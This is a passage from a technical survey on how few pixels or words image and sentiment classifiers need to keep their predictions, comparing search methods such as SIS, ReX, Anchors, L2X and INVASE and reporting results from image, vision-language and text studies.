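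ReX relies on the assumption that the most important pixels lie in the most important rectangles, so it could miss a decisive pixel surrounded by irrelevant ones. Chockler and colleagues say that this could happen, especially in images altered to fool a network, but that they did not encounter it.

The final set always preserves the class for the chosen baseline, but ReX doesn't check whether it can remove any pixels from the set. If two areas of a photograph each suffice, their pixels may alternate in the ranking, and the set can then include parts of both. Kelly and colleagues add that the network's confidence on the set is sometimes very low, since ReX requires only that the class rank first. With 1,000 classes, a class can rank first with a probability of a few per cent.

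The step of adding pixels works with any ranking, so it can also be used to compare rankings. Chockler and colleagues applied it to the rankings from eight other explanation tools. ReX's ranking produced the smallest sets on average for all four datasets and all three networks. Carter and colleagues made a similar comparison for SIS, using rankings from two common feature-scoring methods and from masking each feature separately. These rankings produced considerably larger subsets than backward selection did, so a method can make a network appear to need more of its input than it does.

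### Sampling changes to the rest

All of these searches test a subset against one baseline. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) instead test whether the prediction stays the same when the rest of the input changes. An anchor is a rule such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', predict positive". The method keeps those words, replaces others at random, and runs the model on the results. Koszut's student presentation on the method, also titled *Anchors*, gives the example "This movie is not bad", which becomes "This audio is not bad", "This novel is not bad" and so on.

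The rule's precision is the share of changed texts that keep the same prediction. The user sets a required precision, such as 95%, and a confidence level for the estimate. The search starts with an empty rule, adds one word at a time, and keeps the most promising candidates at each length. It uses most of its samples on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Alibi's *Anchors*, a guide to a software version of the method, describes it as suitable for images, text and tables.

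Sampling avoids the 2^*n* problem when checking a single rule, because the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the length of the text. If 59 random changes all leave the prediction intact, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of such changes would. (If the true share were only 95%, a run of 59 successes would have a probability of 0.95^59, or just under 5%.)

An anchor can be larger than a sufficient subset found by masking. In the five-word example, suppose that random changes leave "the" and "plot" alone but replace "fun" and "slow" unless the rule fixes them. Each replacement is equally likely to score 2 or −1. If the rule fixes only "superb", the total is 7, 4, 4 or 1 with equal probability. Three of these four outcomes keep the confidence above 0.9, so the precision is 75%. If the rule fixes "superb" and "fun", the total is 7 or 4 and the precision is 100%. "Superb" is enough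 when the other words are blank, but a precision of 95% requires "fun" as well.

The result depends on which changes the sampler makes. A sampler that replaces only the noun in "This movie is not bad" never produces "Nobody would claim that this movie is not bad". The sampler can also miss rare exceptions. The first pixel would pass as an anchor for the classifier that copies the first of 784 pixels on all but 783 images, because the sampler would almost certainly never draw one of those 783.

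### Training a network to choose

SIS, ReX and Anchors begin a new search for every input. Chen and colleagues instead train a second network, a selector, to pick the features. Their method is called L2X, short for "learning to explain". For a chosen number *k*, the selector looks for the rule that maximises

*I*(*X*_S; *Y*), with |*S*| = *k*,

where *Y* is the label from the model under study and *X*_S is the selected part of the input. The quantity *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing *X*_S reduces uncertainty about *Y*. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector picks, for each input *x*, the subset that minimises the expected value of log 1/*P*(*Y* | *x*_S). In other words, it picks the *k* words from which one could best guess the model's answer. The probability *P*(*Y* | *x*_S) covers all inputs that share the selected words, so the objective is closer in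 spirit to sampling the rest than to blanking it out.

Nobody can compute this probability directly for a large model, so L2X trains another network to estimate it from the selected features, with zeros in place of the others. The better this network predicts the model's output, the higher the estimate of the mutual information. Apart from sampling error, the estimate never exceeds the true value. Choosing a word is all or nothing, which gives the training algorithm no gradient, so during training L2X replaces the choice with random weights that are mostly close to 0 or 1. After training, the selector gives every word a score in a single run, and the *k* words with the highest scores form the subset.

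Chen and colleagues tested L2X on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. They kept the ten words L2X selected from each review and replaced the rest with zeros. The original network gave 90.8% of these reduced reviews the same label as the full reviews. People who saw only the ten words chose the network's label 84.4% of the time. For a second network, which processes reviews sentence by sentence, keeping one selected sentence preserved the label for about 85% of reviews, and people chose the network's label 77.4% of the time.

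They also divided images of the digits 3 and 8 into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Keeping four patches, or 8% of the image, preserved the network's answer for 95.8% of the images. Each of these tasks has only two classes, so even a poor selection would often preserve the label by chance. For the 9.2% of reviews whose label changed, the ten words were not a sufficient subset.

The fixed size is a further limitation. A review that needs two words still gets ten, and so does one that needs twenty. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number vary. Their selector gives each feature its own probability of being chosen and then makes a random yes-or-no choice for each, as *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

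*D*(*P*(*Y* | *x*), *P*(*Y* | *x*_S)) + *λ*|*S*|.

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the prediction from the subset differs from the prediction from the full input. The second term adds a penalty *λ* for each selected feature.

The penalty per word determines which subset counts as sufficient. Suppose predictions from subsets come from the five-word model with the other words masked. At a penalty of 0.001 per word, the best choice is "superb", "fun" and "slow", which reproduce the confidence of 0.982 exactly. At 0.1 the best choice is "superb" alone, and at 1 it is no words. With a low penalty, INVASE includes "slow", which SIS never does, because INVASE selects words to match the full prediction, while SIS only requires the confidence to exceed a threshold.

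INVASE trains a selector, a predictor that receives only the selected features, and a baseline network that receives all features. The selector learns by trial and error from how well the predictor performs compared with the baseline. *Explaining by Removing* points out that the predictor learns from the true labels, not the outputs of an existing model. INVASE therefore explains its own predictor, and a subset that is sufficient for that predictor may not be sufficient for a separate network trained on full inputs. Learned selectors can also leak the label to the predictor through their choice of features, whatever those features contain.

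### Comparing the guarantees

The methods differ both in how they test a subset and in what they establish about its size.

| Method | Does the subset preserve the prediction? | Can it contain unnecessary features? |
|---|---|---|
| SIS | Yes, at the set threshold | No single feature can go, but a group might |
| Batched Gradient SIS | Yes, at the set threshold | Yes |
| DD-CAM, full search | Yes for the top class, but with internal features masked | No single feature can go, but a group might |
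| ReX | Yes, for the top class | Yes |
| Anchors | For a set share of sampled changes, with high probability | Yes |
| L2X | Often, but not for every input | Yes, because the size is fixed |
| INVASE | Not guaranteed, and only its own predictor is trained for it | Yes, depending on the price |

Combining methods can give a stronger guarantee. If L2X selects ten words from a review, a single run of the original network shows whether they are sufficient. If they are, backward selection within those ten takes only 55 more runs and leaves a subset that would become insufficient if any single word were removed. But this search can't find a smaller subset that uses words outside the ten.

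None of the seven methods is guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient subset, and none proves that the prediction stays the same for every possible value of the remaining features. Such a proof requires a verifier, a program that proves a property of a network for all inputs in a stated range.

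## How few pixels does an image classifier need?

In searches of photographs, the average size of a sufficient subset has ranged from about 2% to about 25% of the pixels. It varies with the network, the search method and how confident the network must be when it classifies the subset.

### Small photographs

The early measurements come from *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, which applied backward selection to CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as "ship", "frog" and "airplane". The researchers kept the 5% of each photograph's pixels that survived longest in backward selection (51 of 1,024) and replaced the others with the dataset mean. They then tested three convolutional networks that had been trained on full images. Convolutional networks combine small neighbourhoods of pixels into larger and larger patterns.

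| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the best 5% of pixels | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.48% | 9.98% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.76% | 10.08% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 93.27% | 10.02% |

Accuracy on the chosen pixels was within half a percentage point of accuracy on full images. On random pixels, it was about 10%, the score a network would get by giving every image the same label.

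The selection procedure explains part of the agreement. It selected pixels to maintain confidence in whatever class the network had already predicted, so it preserved mistakes along with correct answers. Confidence in that class was slightly higher on the 51 pixels than on the full image, by an average of 3.5 percentage points for ResNet20, presumably because backward selection discards pixels that reduce it. There are also about 10^87 ways to choose 51 pixels from 1,024, so a search can find an unusual set that produces a confident answer even though the network can do little more than guess from a typical set.

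Classifiers need fewer than 51 pixels for many images. Among images that a network had classified with at least 99% confidence, the pixel subsets that preserved this confidence averaged 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so requiring 99% confidence may be a weaker test than it seems. Rescaling the outputs of one network of each type brought its confidence closer to its accuracy without changing its predictions. The average subset for ResNet18 then grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image. For VGG16 it grew from 2.2% to 8.3%, but only 23 of the 10,000 test images still reached 99% confidence, compared with 9,048 before.

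People often misclassified images when they saw only these pixels. Four participants classified 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Human accuracy on full CIFAR-10 images is roughly 94%. But the search selected the pixels by testing networks, so the experiment doesn't show how few pixels people would need if the pixels were chosen for human viewers.

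The subsets also worked poorly on other networks. One ResNet18 classified the subsets chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random starting point, scored only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 scored 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Much of the effect of the 51 pixels is therefore specific to one network's weights, although new networks can learn to classify such subsets by training on them. Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient subsets larger, which fits this explanation because the pixels then have to work for most of the networks at once.

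### Larger photographs

ImageNet's standard classification task has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs than CIFAR-10. Inception v3 is a convolutional network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* found that, on average, 9.14% of those pixels were enough for the network to reach at least 90% confidence. That is about 8,200 pixels, more than 300 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 subsets, though the share of the image is only about four times as large. The average covers only images that the network classified with at least 90% confidence when given the full image, 23,080 of the 50,000 in the validation set.

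The share also varies by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin" (a tall fur hat) to 40.0% for "English foxhound". Three of the five classes with the largest subsets are dog breeds. ImageNet contains more than a hundred breeds, so a network may need more of the picture to tell a foxhound from a beagle than to recognise a wallet, for which 1.4% was enough.

Many of the selected pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they included sky. Across a sample of 1,000 images, they clustered along the borders. The gradient-based search may explain some of this clustering, since it also favoured the edges on CIFAR-10. Even so, the network reached 90% confidence on these pixels with much of the object missing.

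An average size also doesn't show how often a fixed share of the pixels is too small for a network to classify the image correctly. The researchers gave two networks only the best 10%, 15% or 20% of the pixels in each validation image and measured the accuracies below.

| Pixels kept | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| Best 20% | 76.8% | 68.4% |
| Best 15% | 76.2% | 61.1% |
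| Best 10% | 73.9% | 45.1% |
| Random 10% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on full images, but 10% of the pixels was enough far less often for ResNet50 than for Inception v3. The search chose pixels only to preserve the top-ranked class, and even for Inception v3 they preserved the rest of the output less well. Top-five accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the five highest-ranked classes, fell from 93.5% to 83.4%, about three times the fall in ordinary accuracy.

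### Fifteen networks compared

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to find sufficient subsets of pixels in 1,000 ImageNet images for 15 networks, three from each of five families. ReX requires only that the network still rank the original class first when given the subset. Inception and ResNet are older convolutional designs, and ConvNeXt is a more recent one. ViT is the standard vision transformer, and EVA is a version of it designed to scale to a billion parameters. The table gives the range within each family on the 500 images with known labels.

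| Family | Accuracy | Average subset | When correct | When wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 88.0–89.4% | 5.0–8.1% | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% |
| EVA | 89.0–89.4% | 5.4–7.0% | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% |
| ViT | 87.2–90.0% | 9.9–15.6% | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% |
| ResNet152 | 82.8–84.2% | 13.4–14.4% | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% |
| Inception | 80.0–84.0% | 23.0–25.0% | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% |

Larger networks, pretrained on more data, tended to have smaller subsets, but not always. ViT Large, the most accurate network in the study, had an average subset of 9.9% of pixels, while one version of the bigger ViT Huge averaged 15.6%, the largest in the ViT family.

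Kelly and colleagues call the networks with small subsets "myopic" and suggest that they may have overfitted. They also suggest that subset size indicates how well a network handles images unlike its training data, such as mostly blank ones. On that view, a small subset is a sign of robustness. The measurements fit both interpretations, because a network can give the right answer from 5% of the pixels whether or not it makes good use of the other 95% when they are present.

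Both studies tested Inception v3. Backward selection needed 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence, while ReX needed 23.9% to meet the easier requirement of putting the class in first place. The ReX figure may be larger partly because the backward selection figure leaves out images with low confidence. The searches also differ, since backward selection can pick out scattered pixels that happen to work well together, whereas ReX ranks pixels by the importance of the regions around them. All these figures are upper limits on the size of the smallest sufficient subset. If ReX gets closer to the smallest subset for some networks than for others, part of the difference between the families is due to the search.

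Kelly and colleagues also measured how much the subsets of different networks overlap, using the Dice coefficient:

Dice(*A*, *B*) = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|).

The overlap score is 1 for identical subsets and 0 for subsets with no pixels in common. The average score ranged from 0.14 between EVA Giant and Inception to 0.30 between ConvNeXt and ViT Large, among the best networks of the five families and on images that they all classified correctly.

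Some of the values are low because the subsets differ in size. If one subset covers 5% of an image and lies inside another that covers 22%, the coefficient is 0.37. But EVA Giant and ConvNeXt have subsets of similar size, and their average was still only 0.29. Two subsets of 5% and 6% scattered at random would average about 0.05, so the two networks' subsets overlap much more than chance would predict, although most of their pixels differ. In a photograph of a seashell, the subset for one ResNet152 lay in a completely different area from the others, which clustered around the upper part of the shell. ReX kept only the highest-ranked subset for each network, so the ResNet might also have recognised the shell from the upper part.

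### Correct and incorrect predictions

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* found that misclassified images had smaller sufficient subsets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold, but Kelly and colleagues found larger subsets for misclassified images. Their average difference was 2.6% of the image's area after accounting for differences between networks, and 3.3% on 50 images from a second dataset.

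The most likely reason is that the first study sets a confidence threshold, while the second requires only that the top class stay the same. At a threshold of 0.99, the first comparison includes only images that the network originally classified with at least 99% confidence, so it includes a misclassified image only if the network was confidently wrong. A small group of misleading pixels may be enough to cause such a mistake, and if so, those pixels will also pass the masking test.

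The second comparison includes every image, and in many of the misclassified ones the top two classes have similar probabilities. Suppose a network gives "hyena" a probability of 0.35 and "grey fox" 0.33. Masking a few pixels could put "grey fox" ahead, so the search may have to keep much of the image to preserve the answer "hyena". If "hyena" starts at 0.95, the search can remove far more of the image before another class overtakes it. Neither study tests this explanation directly, and they also differ in their datasets, networks and search methods.

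Kelly and colleagues propose using subset size as an additional check on a prediction, though they note that its practical value may be limited. A difference of 2.6% of the image would make it a weak check for any single photograph. The content of a subset can be more informative. The best networks all labelled one photograph of a grey fox as a hyena, and their subsets left out the tail, whose black stripe and tip help people recognise the species. For another photograph, ConvNeXt and EVA had very similar subsets but gave different answers, "television" and "home theater".

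### Removing patches at random

A search can find a sufficient subset even if almost all other subsets of that size fail. Removing parts of the image at random shows how common sufficient subsets are. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) did this in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as many vision transformers do, and set randomly chosen patches to zero.

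A transformer called DeiT-S still classified 70% of the images correctly with half the patches removed. ResNet50, a convolutional network of about the same size, scored 0.1%, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. DeiT networks scored up to about 60% with 80% of the patches removed, and the larger DeiT-B scored 37% with 90% removed, which leaves about 20 patches. Many different subsets of patches must be enough for these transformers to classify an image correctly, since the patches weren't chosen to suit the image.

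ResNet50 scored 68.4% on the chosen 20% of pixels in the earlier experiment, so its failure under random removal does not mean that it needs more than half of every image. The blank squares themselves seem to disrupt it, since the transformers could classify many images with the same share missing. Accuracy after random removal therefore depends on how well a network handles masking as well as on how much evidence remains.

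Accuracy also depends on the size of the missing pieces. Naseer and colleagues found that removing half of the pixels individually generally lowered accuracy more than removing half of the image in patches. When they divided the image into 16 large blocks, the transformers lost much of their advantage at high removal rates, probably because the missing blocks often covered everything that identified the object. In another test, they shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 image, where it filled about a third of the area. DeiT-S classified about 63% of these images correctly and ResNet50 about 5%.

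Removing patches still changed the transformers' internal representations. Naseer and colleagues compared the final representation of each image, from which the network computes its answer, before and after removing patches. For DeiT-B, the correlation between the two was 0.90 with a quarter of the patches gone, 0.77 with half gone and 0.56 with three quarters gone. A network can thus give the same label while its representation of the image changes considerably.

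Later tests found that the number of patches a transformer needs also depends on how it was trained. *MixPro* (2023) trained DeiT-S on mixtures of different images, which made it more accurate than the ordinary version at every level of patch removal. *DropKey* (2022) compared two ways of randomly disabling parts of a transformer during training. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the two resulting networks scored 75.7% and 78.0% with 30% of the patches removed.

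### The smallest pieces that people recognise

People can also recognise objects from small, well-chosen parts of an image. In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) looked for the smallest recognisable pieces of ten greyscale images. They tested many pieces from different positions and made five slightly reduced versions of each recognisable piece by cropping it or lowering its resolution. About 14,000 online participants viewed a total of 3,553 pieces. Each person saw only one piece of each image, so that seeing a larger piece couldn't help them recognise a smaller one.

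A piece counted as minimal if at least half of its viewers recognised it but fewer than half recognised any of the five reduced versions. This resembles the condition that SIS guarantees, because each small reduction on its own takes the piece below the threshold. The share of people who recognised the object fell abruptly, by an average of 57 percentage points, between a minimal piece and its least recognisable reduced version. Ullman and colleagues note that losing the same content would have little effect in the full image, where other parts provide much of the same information.

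These pieces are continuous areas, so they preserve edges and the arrangement of parts. The 5% subsets of CIFAR-10 images contain the pixels that best preserved a network's answer, and those pixels did not have to form a shape. This may be one reason people did so badly on them.

Ullman and colleagues also tested computer models, including a deep convolutional network, on the pieces from the human experiment. Between the minimal pieces and the reduced versions, the models' accuracy fell much less than people's did, and the researchers concluded that people use features that the models lacked. But the experiment had selected pieces at the limit of human recognition, so there is no reason to expect a network with a different limit to lose accuracy at the same point.

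Later work supports this objection. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found that sharp drops are common in networks too, and more pronounced than in people. In many cases, a network classified one region of a photograph correctly but misclassified another that differed by a single row or column of pixels. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, made the experiment's conditions more equal for people and machines, and the difference that Ullman and colleagues had reported disappeared.

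The number of pixels alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network or a person still makes the same prediction. One region can be enough to preserve it when a slightly different region of almost the same size is not.

*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* measured the size of the area over which a network combines pixels into a single feature. On a dataset of sketches, allowing areas larger than 47 by 47 pixels, or 4 to 5% of the image, brought little improvement. That percentage applies to each feature separately. The network can combine features from all over the sketch, so it may need far more than 5% of the image in total.

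### Fourteen fixed pixels

All the subsets so far differ from image to image. In *Automatic Input Feature Relevance via Spectral Neural Networks*, Chicchi, Buffoni and colleagues (2024) instead looked for one fixed subset that works for a whole dataset. They trained a network to tell handwritten fives from nines and attached an adjustable multiplier to each of the 784 pixels. A penalty during training pushed these multipliers towards zero, so that only useful pixels kept large ones. After training, they adjusted each multiplier for the strength of its pixel's connections, ranked the pixels by the result, and gave the network only the top-ranked ones.

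A classifier telling fives from nines reached about 90% accuracy with 14 pixels, or 1.8% of the image. These pixels lie in the upper right, where a nine has a closed loop and a five has a gap. Telling zeros from ones took 20 pixels to come close to the full-image accuracy of more than 99%.

With only two digits to choose from, guessing would be right about half the time, and a classifier using 14 pixels still gets about one image in ten wrong. Fixed pixel positions also work unusually well here because the digits are centred and similar in size, so the gap in a five appears in roughly the same place each time. Objects in ordinary photographs vary much more in position.

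The task can be done mostly with a few pixels, but the small number was also partly a result of the training, which penalised the network for using more. When Chicchi and colleagues trained for a shorter time with a weaker penalty, the important pixels spread across nearly the whole image, and the network still classified digits accurately.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, so the pixels they need depend on the question as well as the picture. In *LLMind*, Debnath, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested small models of this type, with up to 4 billion parameters, on 1%, 3% and 5% of the pixels. They filled the gaps between the sampled pixels by interpolation, which produces a blurred version of the whole picture, so the test is closer to lowering the resolution than to masking.

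With 5% of the pixels, spread evenly, models kept between 57% and 79% of their full-image accuracy on three sets of questions. On one set, VQAv2, the model Qwen2.5-VL fell from 87.0% to 59.9%. The share of accuracy kept can overstate how much information the models still got from the image, because guessing also gets some answers right. On Seed-Bench, where each question has four possible answers, LLaVA-OneVision scored 37.8% with the full image and 24.4% with 5% of the pixels. It kept 65% of its accuracy, but guessing would have scored 25%.

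Debnath and colleagues also developed a method that samples some areas more densely than others. With the same 5% of the pixels, it retained 81% to 98% of full accuracy. But the method adjusts its sampling by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. In a test that asked which of two classes a marked object belonged to, Qwen3-VL scored 50.6% with the full image, about the same as guessing, and 71.4% with the adjusted 5%. Trying different samples and checking the answers can raise a score even if the pixels contain too little evidence, so the higher scores do not establish that 5% is enough.

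Small details are a harder case. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. Some services shrink large images before the model processes them, and newer Claude models limit the long side to 2,576 pixels. At that limit, an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel drone photograph keeps about a tenth of its pixels, and a car 20 pixels wide shrinks to about 6.

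Dividing real photographs into up to nine tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points for the Claude and Gemini models. For Gemini, a two-step zoom did at least as well as the tiles while using about 40% as many image tokens, the units in which the model processes a picture. A few hundred of the drone photograph's 48 million pixels could be enough to identify the colour of the car, but the rest of the photograph can't replace them.

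## How few words does a sentiment classifier need?

On beer reviews, networks reached strongly positive or negative scores from about 2 to 4% of the words. Carter and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that process a text word by word, to predict reviewers' scores, from 0 to 1, for a beer's aroma, appearance and palate (how it feels in the mouth). They searched for sufficient subsets in reviews with a predicted score of at least 0.85 or at most 0.45. For aroma, the median subset contained 3.9% of the review's words, and the largest contained 17.3%.

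Typical subsets for a positive aroma score were "smell amazing wonderful", "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "creme brulee brulee". Some negative subsets were a single word, such as "awful" or "vomit". A reader could guess the sentiment from most of these, whereas people usually failed to recognise objects from the pixels that were enough for an image network to classify them. As backward selection masked more of a review, the score barely changed until only a few words remained, then fell steeply.

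Most reviews had only one or two of these non-overlapping subsets. The enthusiastic review mentioned earlier has three. It calls the beer's smell "phenomenal", lists vanilla, bourbon and maple syrup, and later calls the flavour "similarly impressive". With two of the three subsets removed, it still scored at least 0.85.

The size and content of the subsets also depend on the network. Carter and colleagues trained a convolutional network that processes three words at a time and keeps only the strongest response to each learned pattern. Its aroma predictions were almost as accurate as the LSTM's, with a correlation of 0.74 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.76 for the LSTM. When the researchers grouped similar subsets from both networks, "delicious" and "very nice" came only from the convolutional network, while 70% of the group around "complex aroma" came from the LSTM. The convolutional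 network relied more on one- or two-word cues, many of them general praise that could equally describe the taste. Subsets from one network usually failed to reach the threshold on the other.

People had also marked the sentences about aroma in some of the reviews. When Carter and colleagues kept only these sentences, they often failed to preserve a positive LSTM score, though the paper gives no failure rate. In one review the score fell from 0.93 to 0.62, while in another it stayed at 0.90. Where the marked sentences failed, the LSTM needed words from elsewhere in the review, even though these sentences contain far more words than a typical sufficient subset.

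### Reducing a text to one or two words

Searching for ever shorter inputs can leave words that mean nothing to a reader. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word whose loss should lower the model's confidence least, as estimated from a gradient. The method follows several promising orders of deletion at once to find shorter results. Unlike SIS, it has no confidence threshold and stops when the model's answer changes.

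Feng and colleagues report detailed results for three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question by searching a paragraph, and the method shortened the question to 2.27 words on average. In SNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The method shortened the second sentence to an average of 1.50 words. In VQA, a model answers a question about a picture, and the method shortened the question to an average of 2.30 words.

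In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The models had answered all of these examples correctly, but people did much worse on most of the reduced texts.

| Task | People's score on the full text | On the reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 |
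| SNLI, entailment | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. When people had to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they chose each about equally often on most tasks.

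These lengths don't transfer directly to sentiment. The SQuAD model still had the whole paragraph when its question was reduced to "did", and the other models still had the first sentence or the picture. A sentiment classifier has only the film review. Feng and colleagues applied the method to film reviews too and report similar results, but they give no lengths.

They attribute the short inputs to overconfidence, because a model trained on complete texts never learns to be unsure about a fragment. To test this, they trained the models further to give uncertain answers on reduced texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, but the average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.27 to 4.97 words, and the Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?". Two models with nearly the same accuracy can therefore need quite different numbers of words.

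A second model with a different design gave the same answer on 81.3% of the reduced SNLI sentences, compared with about a third expected from guessing among three labels. The pixels that sufficed for one image network rarely worked on another. The reduced sentences probably transferred better because some words in SNLI tend to occur with one label throughout the dataset, so separately trained models can learn the same associations.

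### Shuffled sentences and single cues

If a few opinion words determine the sentiment, their order should matter little. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested this on SST-2 with classifiers built on three related language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. Shuffling all the words in sentences that a classifier had labelled correctly left 84.0% of the labels unchanged on average, where guessing would give 50%. Average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. By contrast, shuffling reduced accuracy to 50.7% on a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

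They then trained RoBERTa to detect swapped words before training it on sentiment. This made the classifier more sensitive to word order, and its accuracy on shuffled SST-2 sentences fell from 84.3% to 77.0%. Its accuracy on ordinary sentences did not improve (94.2% on average, compared with 94.5%). Classifying most SST-2 sentences therefore seems to require little information about word order. But shuffling removes no words, so this doesn't show how many words a classifier needs.

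Pham and colleagues also examined the most important word in each sentence according to LIME, a method that estimates each word's effect by masking random groups of words. They used only sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all of five shuffled versions, about 65% of the dataset. Every sentence whose top word was positive in a sentiment dictionary, such as "thrilling", was itself positive, and 94.4% of those whose top word was negative were negative. They conclude that the label can be predicted from one word for at least 60% of the sentences in the dataset.

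The direct evidence covers only about 37% of the dataset (57% of 65%), because the dictionary contained only about 57% of the top words. The choice of word also depends on the classifier's prediction for the full sentence, because LIME selects words that support that prediction. In a sentence with both "thrilling" and "dull", it would tend to pick "thrilling" if the classifier had predicted "positive". The experiment shows that the top word usually agrees with the label, but not that the classifier would give that label if it received only that word.

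### Measuring the loss of confidence

Whether a label survives is an all-or-nothing test. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales, instead measure how much confidence a model loses. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original prediction on the full text *x*, and let *r* be the rationale, the part of the text selected as the basis for the prediction. The two measures are

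sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*)

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*).

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the model loses little confidence when it receives only the rationale. It also has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses a lot of confidence when the rationale is removed.

A rationale can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier review with eight favourable phrases, each adding 1 to the total, the confidence is 0.9997. Any three phrases alone give 0.953, a sufficiency score of 0.047. The remaining five still give 0.993, so the comprehensiveness score is only 0.006.

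DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to rank the tokens (words or parts of words) in each of a set of film reviews, which averaged 774 tokens. They selected the top-ranked tokens at sizes from 1% to 50% of the review and averaged the results over these sizes. The last column shows how well each ranking agreed with the passages people had marked as evidence.

| Ranking | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Agreement with people |
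|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.417 |
| Gradient | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.385 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.280 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.259 |

When the model was given only LIME's top tokens, its confidence fell by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for random tokens. But deleting LIME's top tokens lowered confidence by only 19 points on average, even though the largest deletions removed half the review. Much of the remaining text must have supported the same prediction, as in the example with eight phrases. LIME had the best scores on both measures, yet its ranking matched the words people marked little better than a random ranking did. This fits the beer-review result that the words a model needs are often not the ones people mark.

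An average loss of 9 points doesn't show how often the predicted label stays the same. The model's confidence might drop a little on every review, or almost to zero on one in ten. A developer can also raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects when words are missing from a text and changes the model's output. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness score of a gradient ranking from 0.03 to 0.73, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.4.

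### Negation and contrast

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels the sentiment of each sentence and of the phrases inside it. Weinbauer and colleagues found that a phrase and its sentence can have opposite labels. For example, "The film's performances are thrilling" is a positive SST-2 sentence, and RoBERTa labelled it positive with a confidence of 1.00 in every word order that Pham and colleagues tried. Adding "never" before "thrilling" makes the sentence no longer positive, even though "thrilling" is still positive by itself.

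A model that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores can't handle negation in general. Suppose "great" is positive and "bad" is negative. For "not great" to be negative, "not" must lower the total. But then "not bad" scores lower than "bad", although most readers would call it mildly positive. The sentiment depends on the two words together, as in parity.

Masking can make "not" look sufficient on its own. In the beer reviews with a negative aroma score, the single word "not" was a complete sufficient subset 247 times, more often than "bad" (104 times). Most subsets in that group came from the convolutional network. The word probably appeared next to praise in these reviews, as in "not great", and the networks probably learned to associate it with low scores. A person who saw only "not" couldn't tell what the reviewer thought of the aroma.

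Some methods of picking sentiment words exclude negations. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a Llama 3 model picks up to three sentiment words to mask in each short sentence. The researchers discard function words and any word shorter than three letters, which rules out "no" and, on most lists of function words, "not". In "It was not good", the procedure would mask "good" but leave "not", which may be enough to keep the label negative.

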